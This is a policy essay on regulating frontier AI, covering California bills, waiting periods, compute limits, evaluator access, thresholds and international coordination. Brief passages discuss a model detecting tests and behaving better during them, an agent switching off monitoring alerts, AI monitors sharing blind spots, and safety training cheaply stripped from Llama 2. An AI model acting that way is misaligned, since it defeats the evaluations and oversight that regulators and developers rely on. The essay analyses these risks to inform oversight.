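Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has already begun working with some. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, which is a good reason to prefer a law. But under AB 1, the Office of Emergency Services holds the power to issue emergency orders, so an evaluator's warning may achieve little unless officials there understand it and act quickly.

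### A standard to meet before release

Moses observes that no California law sets a substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Congress for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release and a power to stop dangerous AI among the gaps in Britain's rules.

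Amodei's November proposals come fairly close to a licence. As quoted in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, they would work like this:

1. The company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the model.
3. Embedded evaluators check that the company's precautions are adequate and work as described.
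4. The government can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.

The procedure for required evaluations matters as much as the power to require them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. If developers submitted 20 models a year and the agency had the staff to evaluate only 12, the other eight would be released without a completed evaluation. A government that disliked the law could raise that number by cutting the agency's budget. The institute also suggests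 that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker and more independent than a new private testing industry.

### Waiting periods

Amodei notes that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Developers have long used models for routine jobs like filtering data. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Developers would therefore have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

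The rule is attractive because inspectors only need to establish when the new model was finished and what the company has used it for, and nobody has to decide whether the model is safe.

However, the delay might be short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from the same family of models,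 so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

Amodei has argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, which is only a rough guess, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Lifland's estimate also assumes that every small improvement triggers a new wait. Amodei would require a wait only for a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid waiting at all by releasing its progress in many small steps.

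### Limits on computing power

SB 27, introduced by State Senator Josh Becker, would combine a waiting period with a limit on the share of a company's computing power used for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The limits would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring groups, describe it in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*.

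The introduced bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so how strict it would be is still undecided. The Office of Emergency Services could later slow progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing power for safety work. Each company would also publish regular reports on its models and how it divides its computing power. White says in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that these reports would be monthly.

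In Gan's model of racing labs, the labs responded to a safety-spending rule by moving computing power from serving customers to capability research. A direct limit on the share of computing power used for research would avoid this problem.

But a percentage limit would let a company expand its research by adding computing power. A developer with 100 units of computing power might use 60 for research. A 30% limit would cut that to 30, but if the developer then doubled its total to 200 units, it could use 60 for research again. That would still be half of what it could have used without the limit, but progress could return to roughly its old speed unless the state kept lowering the percentage.

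Lifland and colleagues worry most that neither the wait nor the limit covers models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Training methods are improving so fast that a new small model may soon be better than older large ones, and a company could then do its research with small models and ignore much of the law. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's newest model and sell the results back to that developer. Independent checks on the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits are supposed to start, and the regulator couldn't conduct audits itself in the meantime.

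The fines would be much larger than SB 53's. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. The bill's drafters haven't chosen that percentage either. At 0.1%, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would risk $50 million a day per violation, enough to make most early releases unprofitable.

### Bans

Mowshowitz says that SB 11, another bill from the same day, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that legislators want a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

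The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would be nearly useless if officials could recognise it only after somebody had built it, so the bill has to cover earlier systems too. But a ban that starts earlier covers more ordinary AI, and critics say this one would criminalise systems people already use.

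Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if that failed.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety research will take. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. If the research takes a year or two, slowing American companies might be enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no purely domestic law could provide enough time.

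### What aircraft certification got right and wrong

Governments have decades of experience with approval before sale. In the United States, a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's standards, and it gets no certificate until it has done so. Drug approval works the same way. CAISI's proposed deadline would do the opposite by allowing a product to be released even if its evaluation was unfinished.

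The risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from about one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Certification is only part of the reason. Better engines and pilot training also helped, as did public crash investigations, which let every manufacturer learn from one company's mistake. AI has no equivalent of those investigations, and California can't share the incident reports it receives under SB 53 with other developers.

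The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees inspect on its behalf. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down if it seemed to be climbing too steeply. The software relied on only one of the plane's two sensors. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

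In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who inspected for the FAA reported undue pressure. The FAA also made a serious mistake of its own when it let the plane keep flying after the first crash, even though its analysts estimated that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company inspectors individually and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

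AB 1 avoids part of Boeing's problem by having the state assign the evaluators. Because they work inside the company, they should also make it harder to change a model quietly after its safety assessment, as Boeing did with its software. This matters more for AI than for aircraft, because developers often retrain their models and give them new tools. But officials could ignore even an excellent evaluator if they fear the consequences of withdrawing a popular product, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be harder to withdraw than an airliner.

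### Whether an auditor can tell a safe model from an unsafe one

Certification also depends on measurements that don't exist for AI. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

3/n

So 3,000 conversations without a failure would show that a chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take three million, which is feasible because another machine can ask the questions. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion.

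Engineers estimate how safe a new aircraft is from what they know about its parts, not by flying it for three billion hours. If two parts each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. The 737 MAX lost this protection because its software used only one sensor. A language model has no parts with known failure rates to combine in this way. Adding a second AI system as a monitor helps less than adding a second sensor, because both systems may miss the same problems.

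The formula also assumes that tests resemble real use. If a model detects tests and behaves better during them, it could pass three million trials and still provide very little evidence of how it behaves in real use. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) similarly concludes that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

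Auditors today can identify some unsafe models and many unsafe practices, but they can't certify that a highly capable model is safe. One successful attempt proves that a model can break into a well-defended network, but failed attempts don't prove that it can't. Auditors can also check a company's precautions without understanding the model, by finding out whether a test environment is cut off from the internet or whether monitoring would catch an agent that switched off the alerts.

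This is a fairly strong argument for starting with rules on security, containment and speed. Lifland makes a version of this argument, preferring limits on computing power to Amodei's plan, which would block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block a model, because the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own risks.

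Limits on the speed of AI development apply equally to careful and careless companies, so a developer that discovers how to make its model safer still can't move any faster. Safety standards don't have this drawback, and a good standard would be better once measurements of safety improve.

### What the limits would cost

Slower AI progress would delay cures and cheaper goods. SB 27 would reduce this harm by letting a company sell a new model during the waiting period, so a hospital could use it from the first day. The remaining harm would come from delays to later models.

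That loss could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save a million lives a year and that a law delays it by four months. About 333,000 people would die because of the delay. Since eight billion people are alive, the law would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 24,000. Someone who shares Amodei's worries could easily believe that it would, but someone who thinks developers would run the same race slightly more slowly might not.

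Critics also say that strict rules protect the companies already ahead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation in June, when Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says his later proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the computing power associated with leading models. He warns that it could burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

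Sacks has a point about duties that begin at 10^25 operations regardless of what a company spends. His objection is much weaker against the strictest rules, because AB 1 places embedded evaluators only at companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research, and SB 27's limits start at $1 billion. Mowshowitz argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, and limiting their research does seem unlikely to protect their lead.

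Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability would avoid delaying harmless products, but it is weak against catastrophes because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets (the judgment-proof problem).

The hardest objection to answer is that any delay at home gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Amodei uses it against a pause, and other critics can use it against his waiting period. But a country with a lead can delay briefly and stay ahead. If American companies are eight months ahead, a four-month delay would still leave them four months ahead, provided that nobody steals their models in the meantime. A two-year delay would put them behind unless China slowed down too.

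## How fast and how far the law can reach

A safety law can come too late or cover the wrong models, and both become more likely the faster AI improves. The evaluator METR tracks that improvement using time horizons. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a wait of m months, they would therefore grow by a factor of

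2^(m/3.6)

The table applies this to some of the waits in AI laws. The last column uses METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, which the essay *METR Time Horizons* cites.

| Wait | Months | Growth at today's rate | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from its main amendments to its start | 6 | 3 times | 2 times |
| EU AI Act, from becoming law to its duties for general-purpose models | 12 | 10 times | 3 times |
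| EU AI Act, from becoming law to fines for breaking those duties | 24 | 100 times | 11 times |
| EU AI Act, postponement of the rules on high-risk uses | 16 | 22 times | 5 times |
| California's auditor registry, from signing to its start in 2029 | 28 | 220 times | 16 times |

The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Those rules have little to do with catastrophic risk. The auditor registry matters more for that, and it has the longest wait in the table.

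These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. Actual growth in 2026 seems to have been a little slower than the formula implies. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, gives a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when SB 53 took effect. By late November, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, which is between five and six times as long. The formula gives nearly eight times. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

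The rate could also rise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

A time horizon ten times as long doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,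 and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But breaking into a network is a software task with an obvious sign of success, so time horizons may be a fair guide to that danger.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of rule. A duty to publish a safety framework makes about as much sense for a much stronger model. A fixed list of dangerous events goes out of date more easily. SB 53's was out of date within seven months, because its definition of a critical incident didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. AB 1 would correct the definition, but probably not before January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI announced the attack. At today's rate, time horizons would grow almost thirtyfold between the attack and the correction.

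### When strong models fall below the threshold

Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about four months at 40% of their maximum speed.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Outsiders had typically guessed too high.

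Whether a law covers a model could depend on how the law counts the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic has clarified that its figure also includes this later training. If so, the two counts are similar, and most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California's law.

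Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because it needs only one model above the line to qualify. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above it and several of the Opus models are below. But SB 53's main duties concern frontier models, so Anthropic could release a strong model below the line without publishing the report the law requires for models above it. LawAI notes that the duty to report incidents is also limited to frontier models. Anthropic publishes reports on smaller models anyway, but a less open company might not.

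The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, so it probably covers most of these models. The AI Act also counts computing power used to generate artificial training data. This partly closes a loophole, because a company can use a large model to generate training data for a small one. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 addressed this more directly by also covering models trained on a frontier model's output, if that training cost more than $5 million.

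Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 operations, as AB 1 proposes, would help for a while. Nesov guesses that the new training methods of 2026 cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third. If that happened every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years.

A threshold based on results would not go out of date in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. More efficient training methods lower the loss, as more computing power does, so efficiently trained models would still reach the limit.

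However, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without approaching the limit. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, or their figures wouldn't be comparable.

LawAI's simpler suggestion is to apply the incident-reporting duty to the developer, so that a company with one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including unreleased ones. This makes sense because it is much easier to identify the few leading companies than to predict which of their models will cause trouble. The rule would still miss a newcomer that builds something dangerous with little computing power.

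### Laws that can keep up

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by making companies follow current best practice instead of naming a particular test. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models with methods that reflect the "state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. But if the whole industry tests badly, the state of the art may be poor.

Courts can sometimes require precautions that most of an industry hasn't adopted. In March 1928, two barges sank in a storm off the American coast. The tugboats pulling them lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Most tugboat owners didn't supply radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners responsible because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A judge could reason the same way about AI companies that fail to isolate their tests.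 But the tugboat ruling came four years after the storm, and AI companies may have replaced their models several times before a court decides what they should have done.

Judges can act sooner by issuing a preliminary injunction, which stops the disputed conduct until the case is decided. The party asking for one usually has to show that it is likely to win, which is hard when the case applies old laws to a new technology.

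Another option is to let an agency update the rules. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. It can also designate an individual model that falls below the threshold. California chose a weaker arrangement. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year.

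LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to add kinds of reportable incident by regulation. Mowshowitz explains that SB 27 would go much further by letting officials change the limits on AI research over time. Ordinary regulations in California still require a public comment period of at least 45 days and can take many months. Emergency regulations take effect within weeks but normally expire after 180 days unless the agency renews them. An agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too, so how well this approach works depends on who runs the agency.

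OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports agreeing on some safeguards now and strengthening them as AI develops. This is sensible if lawmakers strengthen them quickly. But California's first major revision of SB 53 will probably take effect more than two years after the original passed, unless legislators treat it as urgent.

The federal government has sometimes intervened without a new law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model before its public release.

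This kind of intervention is fast, but a company can't plan for it, and officials can use their power for purposes other than safety. Restricting customers' access also doesn't limit a developer's own use of its models, and the attack on Hugging Face began with that kind of use.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. This benefits safety because independent researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. But if someone later finds a dangerous fault, the developer can't withdraw the copies, so a law can do little unless it applies before release.

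Safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, with little effect on its other abilities. The AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, though not the most powerful ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model generally takes on the legal duties of a developer only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A $200 change to a model that cost millions uses far less than that. Criminal law still applies to anyone who then misuses the model, but the police have to find them to enforce it.

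Customers have even less influence here, because a developer loses no revenue when someone stops using a model they downloaded for free.

Rules for closed models can still give people time to prepare. If open-weight models gain a dangerous hacking ability eight months after the best closed ones, restricting the closed models gives software companies eight months to fix their products. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

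### Developers abroad

A country can regulate foreign companies that want to do business there. The AI Act applies to any developer, wherever it is based, that puts a model on the European market. But if the developer has no staff or property in Europe, the EU may struggle to collect a fine.

A country can try to block a foreign AI product. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. The company's open-weight models could still be downloaded from other sites. The order may have protected some users' privacy, but it couldn't stop a criminal from using a DeepSeek model or control how DeepSeek trained its next one.

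To reduce catastrophic risk, a country would therefore need other governments to adopt similar rules. An article on LawAI's site argues that the United States can't both hold back Chinese AI permanently and expect China to agree to a slowdown. China would lose its best chance of catching up if it gave up AI-driven research while American companies kept their advantage in chips. The article suggests offering China equal access to chips in return for a shared limit on the speed of development, much as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal nuclear arsenals.

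The obvious danger is that China could catch up and then break the agreement. The paper accepts that Chinese systems might even take the lead, but argues that a deal probably requires accepting parity.

Each country would also have to check that the other was complying. Many proposals rely on monitoring large groups of chips, and backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for these proposals. A secret project that needs 25,000 chips for four months is fairly hard to hide, but one that needs 2,500 is much easier to hide. Nesov replies that the best models may still need far more computing power than the ones Anthropic was describing. That seems right for now, but each improvement in training methods reduces the computing power needed to cheat.

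### Models that never go on sale

The most capable models are often unreleased, so customers can't choose whether to buy them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data Kaplan published, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. Outsiders know that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, because Anthropic chose to publish the data.

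A boycott could still hurt Anthropic by reducing sales of its other products. But customers would have to object to something they can't see, and the company might accept losing subscriptions in exchange for faster research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

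The law can reach further inside a company, but so far its reach is limited. SB 53's confidential summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can tell the state less by assessing less, as LawAI points out. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development, but that enforcement would begin only at launch. Even if they are right, a company could keep its best research model off the market indefinitely.

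Voluntary access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that can protect secrets.

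Employees have some influence that customers lack. LawAI encourages technical staff to press their companies to promise in their safety frameworks to produce detailed internal reports. Staff who are hard to replace might well succeed, although the company could later remove the promise.

A paper on the same site proposes a rule for research that AI increasingly does by itself. In a "comprehension audit", the people responsible for a piece of work would have to explain it to independent auditors, and its development would stop if they couldn't. The paper finds that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. The rule would need no compute threshold, and it would slow a company down only when its staff stopped understanding their own work. But people can explain a system convincingly without noticing its worst fault.

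### When one market's rules spread

The law may reach beyond its formal limits. Companies that sell worldwide often follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the home of the EU's main institutions. The effect should be strongest where a company can't easily split its product. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, but a company can show European users a different notice at almost no cost.

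ChatGPT's first serious clash with a regulator fits this pattern. Italy's data protection authority restricted the service in March 2023, and OpenAI restored it there about four weeks later after making changes. Some were local, such as an age check for new users in Italy and a form Europeans could use to object to the use of their data. But a few days before the service returned, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may have already planned the setting, but the timing suggests that Italy's restriction at least sped up its release.

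There is also some evidence that Europe's safety rules can have effects elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's Code of Practice, and a company that tests a model for biological risks to comply with EU rules can use the results in other countries. OpenAI's report to the EU on the Hugging Face attack could also help American officials, because the AI Act allows European officials to share some of what they learn with them. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation of such an incident.

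Other companies have withheld products from the EU or rejected its rules. Meta refused to sign the Code, and its licence for the 2024 Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Users elsewhere got the models without any changes that European law might have required. A developer that gives its models away loses little revenue by avoiding a market, so the Brussels effect is probably weakest for open-weight models.

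California has a different kind of influence because so many developers work there. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. This matters most for internal models, which foreign governments can't keep out of their markets because they aren't sold there. A company can avoid European customers by changing a licence, but to escape California's rules on its internal work, it might have to persuade its researchers to move.
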